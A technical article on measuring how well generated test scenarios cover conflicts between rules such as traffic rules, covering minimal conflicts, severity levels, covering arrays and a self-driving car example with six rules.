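# Coverage criteria for conflicts between rules: pairs, higher-order conflicts, severity and context

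## What a rule conflict is and what it means to cover one

An agent that follows several rules, such as a driver, a household robot or a chatbot, will eventually face a situation in which it cannot follow them all. For example, a car should stay on its own side of the road and get its passenger to an appointment, but a van parked across the lane can make it impossible to do both. Engineers call this a rule conflict, while logicians and legal theorists call it a norm conflict. Any particular conflict is rare in recorded behaviour, so developers deliberately generate sets of scenarios that contain conflicts. A coverage criterion specifies which conflicts such a set should contain and how to calculate the share of them it does contain.

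### Rules and active rules

A rule, or norm, states what an agent must or must not do, and includes a way to tell whether and by how much the agent violated it. Most rules apply only some of the time, and formal versions state when. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating driving tests, splits each traffic rule into a precondition (another vehicle reached the intersection first) and a postcondition (the car yields). *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a tool for analysing the normative requirements on a system, uses the form "when trigger then response". A rule is active when its precondition or trigger holds in the current situation.

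The running example is a car with six rules. Each corresponds to one of the 19 driving rules that *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) turned into formulas for a driving benchmark. The violation measures for the first five rules are simplified versions of the paper's, and the measure for the sixth, lateness, is invented.

| Rule | The car must... | Active when | Measure of violation |
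|---|---|---|---|
| P | not hit pedestrians or cyclists | any are near | energy of the impact |
| V | not hit vehicles | any are near | energy of the impact |
| S | stay on the correct side of the road | the road is two-way | how much of the car is over the line, and for how long |
| L | keep to the speed limit | a limit is in force | excess speed |
| C | keep clearance from cyclists | a cyclist is on the road | shortfall from the minimum distance |
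| G | reach the goal on time | the trip has a deadline | minutes late |

### When rules conflict

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, take over a definition from the logician Lou Goble. Two actions or states φ and ψ are in conflict when φ is obligatory, ψ is obligatory, and the two are not possible together:

Conflict(φ, ψ) ↔ Oφ ∧ Oψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ)

Here O means "it is obligatory that" and ◇ means "it is possible that". A prohibition counts as an obligation to refrain. For judging scenario sets, a slightly wider definition is more useful because it covers any number of rules. Under this definition, a rule conflict is a situation in which no available behaviour satisfies all the active rules.

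Take a street with one lane in each direction. A van has parked so that it fills the car's lane, nothing is coming the other way, and the passenger has a train to catch. If the car pulls out around the van, it violates S. If it waits for the van to leave, it violates G. Hitting the van would not clear the way, and breaking the speed limit would not help either. S and G are in conflict, and dropping either one makes the rest easy to keep. (Some conflicts appear only when three or more rules are active together.)

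Neither rule is at fault, and on an empty street the car can easily keep both. The conflict also depends on what the car can do. If a side street leads round the van in time, there is no conflict. Speed matters too. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a car that comes upon an obstacle too fast to stop, with a double line on one side and clear road beyond it. If the obstacle were the van, the conflict would be between V and S, and the passenger's train would no longer be part of it.

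Requirements engineers have formalized this dependence. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) calls a rule "situationally conflicting" if it can be triggered in a situation where no rule has yet been broken, but no continuation satisfies every rule. In one example, a rule requires opening a curtain within 40 minutes, and ten minutes later a second rule forbids opening it for the next 30, which is all the time left to comply. If the second rule had taken effect five minutes sooner, the ban would have ended five minutes before the deadline, leaving time to obey both.

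Reading the text of the rules therefore finds only some conflicts. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of traffic-rule reasoning, labels two rules as conflicting when one makes an action obligatory and the other forbids the same type of action. It then uses a language model to check whether both rules can apply at the same place and time. The method suits rules such as "overtake" and "do not overtake". It would probably miss the conflict in the van example, because "reach the goal on time" and "stay on the correct side" mention no common action and conflict only when the lane is blocked.

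The definition also misses some conflicts. Braga, Haeulser and Santos (2017), in *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective*, report legal theorist H. Hamner Hill's objection that a test of joint compliance is too narrow. One cannot comply with a permission, so the test never detects a conflict that involves one, such as a permission to park where another rule forbids it. The test is enough for the six rules of the car, because they are all duties or prohibitions.

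### Priority, rulebooks and severity

A priority relation determines which rule should give way when an agent cannot keep both. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) lists three heuristics common in multi-agent systems: prefer the more specific norm, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. These don't help much with the car's rules, which are all general and all in force at once, so its designer has to rank the rules.

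A rulebook is a way to write down such a ranking. Censi and colleagues developed it for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. An outcome *x* is a full history of what the car and everyone around it did. A rule is a function *r* that gives each possible outcome a number from zero upwards, the degree of violation, with *r*(*x*) = 0 for full compliance. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a preorder, which is a ranking that allows ties and can leave two rules unranked relative to each other.

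The ranking of rules also ranks outcomes. Outcome *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule on which *x* does worse, *x* does better on some higher-ranked rule. Censi and colleagues apply this to a car with an obstacle ahead and four possible paths. The car can stop behind the obstacle (*a*), stay in its lane but pass too close (*b*), or cross the lane boundary on a shorter path (*c*) or a longer one (*d*). Their rulebook puts "do not stay blocked" at the top and path length at the bottom, with lane keeping and clearance in between and unranked against each other. This makes *a* the worst path and *c* better than *d*, but it does not rank *b* against *c*. If the designer adds that lane keeping outranks clearance, the order from best to worst is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. If clearance outranks lane keeping instead, the order is *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*.

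Published rulebooks differ on whether the car should pass the van. In the example just described, getting past the obstacle outranks lane keeping, so the car should pull out. Chang and colleagues rank progress towards the goal among the lowest priorities in their baseline, below compliance with the road layout, so the car should wait behind the van until it leaves. They offer the baseline only as a starting point and note that an ambulance on duty may need the reverse. Even so, a scenario that sets S against G is the direct way to find out which ranking a car has.

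Conflicts come in degrees because a rule measures how much it is violated. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues prefer to count the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed, rather than score the limit as kept or broken. This is so that a car with good reason to break the rule breaks it as little as it can. The severity of a conflict is how badly the agent must violate one rule if it keeps the others. In an invented case, the car is 1.8 metres wide and the van leaves 1.2 metres of the lane free. Keeping G then puts at least 0.6 metres of the car over the line, or the full 1.8 metres if the van fills the lane. Keeping S instead might delay the car by two minutes or twenty. An agent that handles the mild case correctly may still get the severe one wrong.

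### Why developers generate scenarios, and the two uses of a set

Conflicts occur on real roads. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane when a scooter rider fell in front of it, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to spare its passengers a large puddle. But collecting such events from real driving is slow, and waiting for them to arise by chance in a simulator is not much better. Saha and colleagues counted 15 physically possible ways to meet the preconditions of a handful of rules from Virginia's driving laws. With 80 simulations per method, randomly placed traffic reached two or three of the 15, depending on the driving agent, and five when there were ten times as many vehicles. Scenarios built for the purpose reached 12. These figures concern one rule's precondition at a time. A conflict requires at least two active rules and no action that satisfies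 them all, so random traffic should produce conflicts even less often.

Test cases for agents that work in text are easy to generate, and the sets are large. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes more than 300,000 generated queries that each force a trade-off between two values. *C-VARC* (2025), a corpus of Chinese value rules, contains 80,901 pairs of conflicting rules, and its pipeline prompts a language model for five dilemmas per pair.

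Developers use such sets for two purposes, and a gap in coverage does different damage in each.

- **Learning priorities.** People judge what the agent should have done in each scenario, and an algorithm fits a ranking to the judgments. Chang and colleagues did this with human preferences between trajectories in 92 driving scenarios, swapping the ranks of groups of rules until the rulebook matched the preferences as well as it could. If a conflict is missing from the set, nobody has told the agent which rule gives way, and it falls back on a default or on a guess from other cases.
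- **Testing an agent that already has priorities.** Here the ranking is fixed and the question is whether the agent acts on it. Chang and colleagues also ran two driving agents through 227 scenarios and scored the violations against a rulebook. A conflict missing from a test set lets a fault go unseen, and the agent's score gives no hint of it.

Developers can use one collection of scenarios for both training and evaluation if they divide it. Ma and colleagues used 80 percent of their driving samples for training and kept 20 percent for evaluation. Developers then need to count coverage separately for each part. If a rare conflict has only two scenarios, and each independently has a 0.8 probability of going to training, the chance that the evaluation part has neither is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent.

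### Factors, levels and covering arrays

Software testers have faced a similar counting problem for decades, and most of the vocabulary of coverage comes from them. A factor is a property that varies between scenarios, and a level is one of the values it can take. Three yes/no factors (rain, darkness, oncoming traffic) give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible scenarios. Four of them are enough for the following table:

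| Scenario | Rain | Dark | Oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

A table of yes/no values is a covering array of strength two if every pair of columns contains all four combinations of yes and no. *TestifAI* (2026), a method for testing deep-learning systems, uses arrays of this kind to try every combination of severity levels for each pair of image distortions, while the other distortions can be at any level.

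The matching measure is t-way coverage, the share of all combinations of levels of any *t* factors that appear in at least one scenario. The table has three pairs of columns with four possible combinations each, and all twelve appear, so its two-way coverage is 100 percent. Without scenario 4, only nine would appear, and coverage would be 75 percent. The full table's three-way coverage is only 50 percent, since four of the eight possible three-way combinations never occur. Testers accept this because they assume that most failures require a combination of only a few factors, an assumption *TestifAI* states openly. They also leave impossible combinations out of the count. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which constraints rule out two of 36 combinations.

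### What it means to cover a conflict

Full coverage of factors does not guarantee coverage of rule conflicts. If there is no van in any of the four scenarios above, the set still has full two-way coverage of rain, darkness and traffic, but it may contain no conflict between S and G. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of tests for visual question answering, states that "the factorization determines the guarantee", meaning that an array covers only combinations of the factors its designer chose. Making each rule a factor, with the levels active and inactive, comes closer but is still not enough, because rules can be active together without conflicting. On an uneventful drive to work, S, L and G are all active and the car follows all three.

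A coverage claim for a scenario set should therefore specify which conflicts, severities and contexts count, and what share of them the set contains. The number of scenarios does not measure that share. A thousand scenes of vans in blocked lanes all cover the conflict between S and G, but they may never make the car choose between hitting a vehicle and crossing the line. The share also means little without the list of conflicts it is based on. The value scenarios in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* draw on a taxonomy of 3,307 values, which form about 5.5 million pairs. Even if no pair came up twice, 300,000 scenarios would cover about 5.5 percent of them. Whether that is poor coverage depends on how many of those pairs can conflict.

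No published coverage criterion defined on rule conflicts themselves turned up in the literature on software testing, self-driving cars, normative requirements or language models. What exists stops one step short:

- In access control, *On-line tracing of XACML-based policy coverage criteria* (2018) defines coverage rule by rule, according to whether a test request matches a rule's target and condition.
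- For self-driving cars, the review *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found three criteria in use, on requirements, scenarios and situations, with requirements coverage the most common.
- *WM-Cov* (2026), also on driving, combines coverage of single features with coverage of pairs, but the features are matters such as operating conditions, interactions between road users and level of risk.
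- Chang and colleagues measure how well their scenarios cover manoeuvres and positions, and separately count the distinct combinations of rules that an agent violated. Such a combination need not be a conflict, because a bad driver can break two rules where a good one would have kept both.

The closest example comes from medicine. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built 50 clinical dilemmas around four values (autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice) and reported how many cases set each of the six pairs of values in tension. They give no rule for how many cases each pair should have or how severe the tension should be.

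## Listing the conflicts that can occur

The denominator of a coverage figure is the number of conflicts that a scenario set should contain. To find it, a developer first counts the combinations of rules that might conflict. The car's six rules form 15 pairs and 20 triples. The driving benchmark behind the example has 19 rules, which form 171 pairs and 969 triples, and 524,268 combinations of two or more rules in total. Most combinations never conflict, so the developer then has to find the ones that can.

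A combination of rules is a feasible conflict if the agent may meet at least one situation in which the rules conflict and dropping any one of them would let the agent follow the rest. The last condition excludes rules that are active but don't contribute to the conflict. In the van example, L is such a rule, so the conflict is S–G. One situation is enough to list a combination, but removing it requires a reason that holds in every situation, which is much harder to be sure of.

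### The fifteen pairs

Eleven of the 15 pairs can conflict. The situations below are invented, and each assumes that the car has no other way out.

| Pair | Situation |
|---|---|
| P–V | A child runs into a one-way street, too close for the car to stop. The only way round is into a parked car. |
| P–S | A child runs into a two-way street, and the only way round is over the line. |
| P–C | A child runs out, and the only way round passes too close to a cyclist. |
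| P–G | A long procession crosses the road, and the car will be late if it waits. |
| V–S | The vehicle ahead stops dead, and the only way round is over the line. |
| V–C | The vehicle ahead stops dead, and the only way round passes too close to a cyclist. |
| V–L | A lorry with failed brakes gains on the car, which can stay ahead only by speeding. |
| V–G | A fallen moped blocks a one-way street. The car could push it aside or wait for the owner. |
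| S–G | A parked van fills the car's lane. |
| L–G | The trip starts late, and only speeding would make up the time. |
| C–G | A slow cyclist rides down a narrow one-way street. The car has room to squeeze past, but not at the minimum distance. |

The other four pairs, P–L, S–L, S–C and L–C, cannot conflict on their own, because slowing down or staying behind satisfies both rules. Braking for a pedestrian never breaks the speed limit, and a car that stays behind a cyclist can keep its distance, stay in its lane and obey the limit. If this makes the car late, the conflict also involves G.

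The list also depends on where the car drives. The car's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designed it for. If that domain covers only motorways, the car meets no pedestrians, cyclists or two-way roads, so P, S and C are never active. At most three of the 11 pairs remain: V–L, V–G and L–G.

Sometimes the agent cannot keep a rule even when no other rule applies. In a traffic jam, a cyclist may ride past the stationary car at less than the minimum distance, and the car cannot prevent it. Requirements engineers call this an obstacle, a term that *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) uses only when a single goal is inconsistent with the facts of the domain. It makes sense to set such cases aside first, because otherwise C would seem to conflict with every other active rule.

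### A conflict of three rules

Now put the cyclist on a road with one lane in each direction. The cyclist is slow, nothing is coming the other way, and the passenger is short of time. The car has three options:

- **Stay behind.** This keeps C and S, but the car arrives late and violates G.
- **Pull out over the line.** This keeps C and G but violates S.
- **Squeeze past within the lane.** This keeps S and G but violates C.

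The car can keep any two of the three rules but not all of them, so C–S–G is a minimal conflict of order three. A set of scenarios covering all 11 pairs could still miss it, because S–G and C–G would appear in separate scenes, such as the van and the narrow street, where the car doesn't face this three-way choice.

On a road with no second lane, the same scene produces only the pairwise conflict C–G, because the car cannot pull out even if it ignores S. The list should include both C–G and C–S–G. A minimal conflict cannot contain a smaller conflict that occurs in the same situation, but these two occur on different roads.

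Some published definitions exclude such a triple. Olson and colleagues define a conflict as holding between two norms that apply in the same context and evaluate behaviour inconsistently. A developer who uses that definition will check only the 15 pairs.

Like C–S–G, P–V–S is a conflict of order three. If a child runs out between a row of parked cars and a clear oncoming lane, the car can hit the child, hit a parked car or cross the line. A complete list would require checking all 20 triples in this way. For the calculations here, the example's list contains only the 11 pairs and C–S–G, 12 entries in total.

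### Minimal unsolvable subsets

Checking by hand works for six rules, but not for 1,140 pairs and triples. Researchers in automated planning, who build programs that find sequences of actions to reach given goals, have a formal version of the minimal conflict. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) calls it a minimal unsolvable goal subset, which is a set of goals that no plan achieves, although each smaller subset has a plan that achieves it.

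A simple way to find one is to remove rules one at a time. In the two-lane cyclist scene, suppose P, S, L, C and G are active.

1. Ask the planner for a plan that keeps all five rules. There is none.
2. Remove P and ask again. There is still no plan, so P is not needed for the conflict and stays out.
3. Remove L. There is still no plan, so L stays out too.
4. Remove S. Now a plan exists (pull out), so S goes back in.
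5. Do the same with C and then with G. Each time a plan exists, so both go back in.

After six queries to the planner, the rules left are S, C and G, which form one minimal conflict. A situation may contain several. Suppose a van blocks the lane and the car is so late that it would also have to speed after passing. The car cannot keep both S and G because of the van, or both L and G because of the time, so the situation contains two minimal conflicts, S–G and L–G.

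*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) pairs this idea with the minimal correction set, a set of goals whose removal makes the task solvable, while removing only some of them does not. The correction sets are the minimal hitting sets of the unsolvable subsets, which means that each contains at least one goal from every unsolvable subset and would miss a subset if any of its goals were dropped. In the scene with the van and the late start, there are two correction sets, so the car can give up either G alone or both S and L. A developer can therefore use the list of conflicts to find every minimal way to make a task solvable.

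The number of sets of either kind can grow exponentially with the number of goals. No minimal conflict in a situation can contain another, so six rules allow at most 20 of them at once, but 19 rules allow up to 92,378. Real situations should contain far fewer. The larger practical problem is that a planner's answer holds for only one situation, so the developer has to repeat the search over many roads, speeds and deadlines. Each rule must also take a yes-or-no form. Fouilhé and colleagues allow goals about a whole plan, such as never taking the children shopping, so a planner of this kind could handle "never cross the line", but it would not record how far over the line the car went.

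### Rules with triggers and deadlines

Requirements engineers can search over situations and rules together. This method applies to SLEEC rules, which express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements in the form "when trigger then response", with optional deadlines and exceptions. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* distinguishes the situational conflicts described earlier from vacuous ones. A rule is in vacuous conflict if triggering it leads to a violation in every situation. For example, if one rule requires a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request and another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after the same request, every request leads to a violation.

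To find a vacuous conflict, the tool translates all the rules into logic and adds the statement that one of them is triggered. A solver then looks for a sequence of events that satisfies the rules and this statement. If none exists, the triggered rule is in vacuous conflict, and the solver's proof identifies the other rules responsible.

Situational conflicts are harder to find because the tool must show that some history exists after which every continuation fails. Since every deadline defines an unbroken stretch of time, the solver can instead search for a reachable moment when a rule is triggered while bans from other rules cover the whole period allowed for its response. Any conflict found this way is real, but the search misses what the paper calls transitive conflicts, in which no response is blocked at the moment the rule is triggered. An empty result therefore does not prove that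 a rule set has no situational conflicts.

The researchers applied the tool to 233 rules from nine case studies, including care robots, a forest drone and a system that makes self-driving cars give priority to emergency vehicles. They found 20 situational conflicts and no vacuous ones. Each conflict involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 environmental conditions in the case study, so the rules clashed only in narrow circumstances. All the checks for a case study took less than 50 seconds on a laptop, but developing, collecting and evaluating the nine case studies took about 140 hours of human work.

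Those 233 rules form 3,106 pairs within their case studies. Even if all 20 conflicts were between two rules, only 0.6 percent of these pairs would conflict. The rules had already been through a manual review, which probably removed some conflicts. The counts are also uncertain, because the abstract gives 62 problems of all kinds in the 233 rules, while *LEGOS-SLEEC*, a later paper on the tool, gives 40. Still, most pairs of rules in these systems appear to be unrelated.

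*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes two complementary checks. The FDR model checker compares SLEEC rules two at a time, while LEGOS-SLEEC checks the whole set together. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows why the whole set matters. One rule says that a first event requires a second within five hours, and another says that the second requires a third within five hours. A further rule bans the third event for ten hours after the first. Just after the first event, the agent could keep any two of these rules, but not all three. Once the second event has happened, the rule requiring the third event and the rule banning it conflict on their own, so the three-rule conflict becomes a conflict between two rules, as in the cyclist example.

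For someone building scenarios, the most useful output is the situation that comes with each conflict. For example, the tool in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) reported a conflict in a patient-monitoring system with enough detail to outline a test scenario. A patient's new consent profile rules out outdoor tracking while such tracking is under way, so the system must both stop tracking to respect the consent and continue tracking to meet its monitoring goal.

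### Boundary conditions

An older line of work in requirements engineering starts from the circumstances that cause a conflict. Its standard example is a controller for a pump in a mine. The controller should switch the pump on when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and off when methane is present, to prevent an explosion. Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023) point out in *ACoRe* that this specification is consistent, since the water may never get high. The goals conflict only if high water and methane occur together.

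That circumstance is a boundary condition. Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm*, give the usual definition. Let *Dom* be the known facts about the domain, such as the effect of the pump on the water level, and let *G*₁ to *Gₙ* be the goals. A statement φ is a boundary condition if it meets three requirements:

- **Inconsistency:** *Dom*, φ and all the goals cannot be true together.
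- **Minimality:** if any one goal is left out, *Dom*, φ and the remaining goals can be true together.
- **Non-triviality:** φ does not merely state that the goals fail.

For S and G, a boundary condition might be "the lane stays blocked until after the deadline, the other lane is clear, and there is no other route". The minimality requirement is the same as for a minimal conflict, so every goal in the set has to be necessary to the conflict. A developer therefore cannot find the conflicting pairs by entering all six rules at once, and has to run the search separately on each pair and each triple. There is also little published experience with larger conflicts, since half of the 16 specifications that Zhong and colleagues used have exactly two goals.

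Search programs find many boundary conditions, many of them redundant. For the mine pump, "high water and methane occur together at some point" and "high water and methane are always present" both qualify, though the second is a special case of the first. Zhong and colleagues found that in most of their specifications, more than 70 percent of the boundary conditions were within two or three small edits of another. They used this similarity to find about ten times as many boundary conditions as earlier methods. The larger set helps engineers pick out the more general conditions, but it does not mean that there are ten times as many conflicts.

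Keeping only the most general conditions does not solve the problem, because a general condition can include circumstances that do not lead to a conflict, as Luo (2021) observes in *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?*. An invented example for the van is "the lane is blocked with no way round in time, or the car crosses the line for no reason". This condition meets all three requirements and is more general than its first half alone, but its second half describes only a violation of S and does not involve G. Luo's finer test, which compares boundary conditions with one another, sharply reduced the number that engineers had to review.

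A coverage denominator should therefore count sets of rules, not boundary conditions. The two boundary conditions for the mine pump describe the same conflict between two goals. Differences between boundary conditions can still help testers choose the contexts in which to test that conflict.

### Soft conflicts

Some rules can be followed together, but an agent seldom manages it. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) calls a pair of instructions a hard conflict if no response can follow both, and a soft conflict if following both is difficult but possible. One of the paper's examples pairs an instruction to write at least 300 words with an instruction not to repeat any word.

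The researchers measured soft conflicts on 538 queries, each with ten instructions on things such as length, format and keywords. They excluded known hard conflicts in advance and used a program to check compliance with each instruction. For each pair of instructions, they gave a model the query with only those two, collected several responses, and counted the responses that broke at least one of the two instructions. For each query, they then added up the counts for all the pairs and divided the total by the number of instructions.

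The table gives their results for Meta's Llama-70B. The correlation is between the score and the share of instructions the model followed after a round of rewriting. The middle row, calculated for comparison, shows what the score would be if the average pair caused as much trouble in every set as in the sets of two.

| Number of instructions | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average conflict score | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.59 | 2.03 |
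| Score if the average pair stayed the same | 0.24 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 1.68 | 2.16 |
| Correlation with compliance | −0.79 | −0.63 | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.37 |

The score rises from 0.24 to 2.03 almost entirely because there are more pairs. In a set of ten instructions, each instruction has nine partners instead of one, and nine times 0.24 is 2.16. The average pair is no worse in a large set than in a small one, as expected, because the researchers made the smaller sets by randomly deleting instructions from the larger ones.

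A high score for a pair also does not prove that its instructions interfere with each other, because one difficult instruction can cause the failures. Llama-70B initially followed 88 percent of instructions in the sets of two. If the failures were independent, at least one of the two would fail in about 23 percent of responses. The measured score of 0.24, read as a share of responses, is almost the same. To identify a soft conflict, a developer would also need to test each instruction alone. For example, if a model follows each of two instructions 90 percent of the time when each is given alone, it should follow both about 81 percent of the time. If it follows both only 50 percent of the time, the gap of 31 points suggests a soft conflict.

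The weakening correlation suggests that conflicts between pairs are only part of the problem. Elder and colleagues suggest that models may struggle with long lists of instructions, or that some conflicts may involve more than two instructions. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Their example of the second is a set of limits on the number of words, the number of sentences and the words per sentence. With invented numbers, a model might have to write at least ten sentences of at least 20 words each, in no more than 150 words. It can satisfy any two of these limits but not all three, because ten 20-word sentences take 200 words. Raising the maximum to 210 makes the task possible but tight, which turns a hard conflict into a soft one.

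Soft conflicts are best kept on a separate list. They depend on the agent, since a better model may handle a pair of rules that a weaker one can't. They also call for a different kind of judgment, because the right response is to keep both rules without giving either priority.

### How the list goes wrong

The most basic error is a missing rule. If the designer of the car forgets C, the pairs P–C, V–C and C–G disappear from the list along with C–S–G. A scenario set that covers the remaining eight pairs then scores 100 percent, although it covers only eight of the 12 conflicts. An experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests how large the effect could be. A lawyer and a doctor worked systematically through the abilities of a robot for people with dementia and wrote 57 rules, among which the tool found 24 conflicts. A philosopher and a psychologist wrote 19 rules for a lung-disease app without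 such guidance, and the tool found no conflicts. The difference cannot be attributed entirely to the method, because the systems and the rule writers also differed. But 57 rules form more than nine times as many pairs as 19, so a short list can look consistent merely because it has fewer pairs that could conflict.

Exceptions can hide conflicts too. Under one rule in the same paper, a robot opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed. The exception settles a conflict between autonomy and privacy, so a checker reports nothing. The nine case studies contain 111 such exceptions. The dressing robot alone has 39, and only one reported conflict. The same thing can happen with the mine pump. One repair that Carvalho and colleagues discuss is to switch the pump on only if the water is high and there is no methane. That makes the specification consistent, but a tester still needs to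 know what the controller does when the water is high and methane is present. The developer should therefore list conflicts before adding exceptions, or treat every exception as a possible conflict.

A poor model of the world can also cause an analysis to miss real conflicts. The SLEEC tool originally treated all terms as unrelated. It found no conflict between two responses to a low battery, muting notifications and sending the user a warning, because its model did not include the fact that a muted device cannot deliver a warning. Feng and colleagues used a language model to suggest relations between terms in the nine case studies. The people who had written the rules accepted 53 of its 103 suggestions. With these added, the tool found six vacuous conflicts, meaning rules that could never be triggered without a violation, in rule sets where it had previously found none. Manual review had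 missed them too. Human review of the relations is just as important, because the 50 rejected suggestions could have created false conflicts.

The car example has a weakness of the same kind. S–C is off the list because the car can always stay behind a cyclist riding in the same direction. If a cyclist comes towards the car on the wrong side, stopping does not preserve the minimum distance, and the car may have to cross the line to obey C. The 11 pairs are therefore correct only if the car never meets such a cyclist, and a developer who expects one should add S–C as a twelfth.

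The opposite error is to leave impossible combinations in the denominator. A set that covers all 11 feasible pairs scores 73 percent if the developer divides by 15. If the denominator includes all 15 pairs and 20 triples, a set that covers all 12 listed conflicts scores 34 percent. A developer who then tries to fill the gap for S–L will end up with scenarios that contain no such conflict.

Wrongly excluding a possible conflict is harder to notice than wrongly including an impossible one. An impossible pair on the list shows up as a gap that someone may investigate, but nobody looks for a pair that has been crossed off. It helps to record a situation in which each listed conflict can occur and a reason for each exclusion, and to mark the rest as undecided. The developer can then report coverage as a range. In a hypothetical case with 11 feasible pairs, two undecided pairs and scenarios for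 nine of the feasible ones, coverage is 69 percent (9 of 13) if both undecided pairs are feasible and 82 percent (9 of 11) if neither is.

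## Choosing levels of severity and context

One scenario for each of the 12 conflicts on the example car's list would give full but weak coverage. The scenario for S–G might be a van that will move off in ten seconds, on an empty road in daylight, which leaves long waits and oncoming traffic untested. To count such differences, a developer has to turn severity and context into factors with levels.

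### Two numbers for each pair

A conflict between two rules leaves the agent two ways out, so its severity takes two numbers. They are the least possible violation of A if the agent keeps B, and the least possible violation of B if it keeps A. Using *A*(*x*) for the degree to which outcome *x* violates rule A:

severity of A = the minimum of *A*(*x*) over outcomes with *B*(*x*) = 0

severity of B = the minimum of *B*(*x*) over outcomes with *A*(*x*) = 0

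Both minima range only over outcomes that the agent can bring about and that satisfy all the other active rules. The violation functions come from Censi and colleagues' rulebooks, and the two minima are an addition. Taking the minimum keeps the severity of a conflict from depending on how well the car drives. A car that passes the van and then stays on the wrong side of the road longer than necessary has driven badly, but this doesn't make the conflict more severe.

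In an example with invented figures, the trip has no time to spare, and passing the van puts the car over the line for six seconds. If the severity of S is measured in metres multiplied by seconds, it is 10.8 when the van fills the lane and the car's full 1.8 metres must cross. It is 3.6 for the narrower van described earlier, when only 0.6 metres must cross. The severity of G is the length of the wait, which could be ten seconds or ten minutes.

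The two numbers are either both zero or both above zero, so the developer can quickly check whether a scenario that looks like a conflict is one. For example, if the passenger has five minutes to spare, a ten-second wait breaks no rule, so both numbers are zero and the scenario contains no conflict.

The developer sets levels for each number separately, so doesn't have to convert metre-seconds into minutes. With a mild and a severe level for each number, a pair has four combinations. These are easy to build for S–G, because the width of the van determines one number and the length of the wait determines the other. They are harder to build for P–V. When the choice is between hitting a child and hitting a parked car, the energy of either impact grows with the square of the moving car's speed, so doubling the speed roughly quadruples both numbers. A scenario that is severe for P and mild for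 V needs some other difference, such as a parked car far enough away that the moving car loses most of its speed before reaching it.

A conflict of order three needs three numbers. Each is the least possible violation of one rule if the agent keeps the other two. With two levels per number, the 11 pairs have 44 combinations and C–S–G has eight, so the list grows from 12 entries to as many as 52.

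### Where the right choice flips

Suppose the designer wants the car to pull out if waiting would make it more than a minute late and nothing is coming. If the oncoming traffic leaves only gaps so short that a small misjudgement would cause a crash, the car should stay put. The right choices are then:

| | Oncoming lane empty | Oncoming lane busy |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten-second wait** | wait | wait |
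| **Ten-minute wait** | pull out | wait |

When the lane is empty, the answer changes at some waiting time between ten seconds and ten minutes. When the wait is ten minutes, the answer depends on whether traffic is coming, although neither severity number changes, because the car would be just as far over the line for just as long. None of the six rules measures how close the car comes to a crash, so the context has to include oncoming traffic as a factor.

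If the traffic leaves no gap, the car cannot pull out without hitting someone, so V and G conflict as well. No outcome keeps both, and the severity of S is undefined. The right choice is still to wait, but V alone would explain that choice, so the scenario provides little evidence of how the car ranks S against G.

Under a strict ranking, the car's choice does not flip as the delay grows. With S above G in a rulebook, the car waits whether the delay is ten minutes or ten hours, because no gain on a lower rule makes up for a loss on a higher one. With G above S, it crosses the line even to save ten seconds. A designer who wants a flip at one minute can split G into two rules, ranking "no more than a minute late" above S and "not late at all" below it. Scenarios at a single severity cannot distinguish this split ranking from a strict one, because it gives the same answer as S above G at ten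 seconds and the same answer as G above S at ten minutes.

### Setting the levels

Levels should therefore fall on both sides of the point where the correct action changes. If every scenario in a test set has a wait of ten or thirty seconds, a car that never crosses a line gets a perfect score. A car that always crosses also gets a perfect score if every wait is ten minutes or longer and the other lane is always clear.

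Testing one level on each side catches both of these cars but misses many others. A car that stops waiting after 15 seconds and a car that waits nine minutes both pass at ten seconds and at ten minutes, though neither does what the designer wanted. Adding waits of 45 and 75 seconds exposes both. In a test set, the designer knows the intended flip, so the extra levels belong close to it.

When a set is meant for learning priorities, the developer doesn't yet know the level at which the priority changes. The developer can start with two levels far apart and ask people about a case in between. For waits between ten seconds and ten minutes, the midpoint on a ratio scale is about 77 seconds. The longest wait in that range is 60 times the shortest. One answer narrows the range to a ratio of about eight, two answers to about three, and three answers to about 1.7. People disagree with each other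 and contradict themselves, so in practice each step takes more than one answer.

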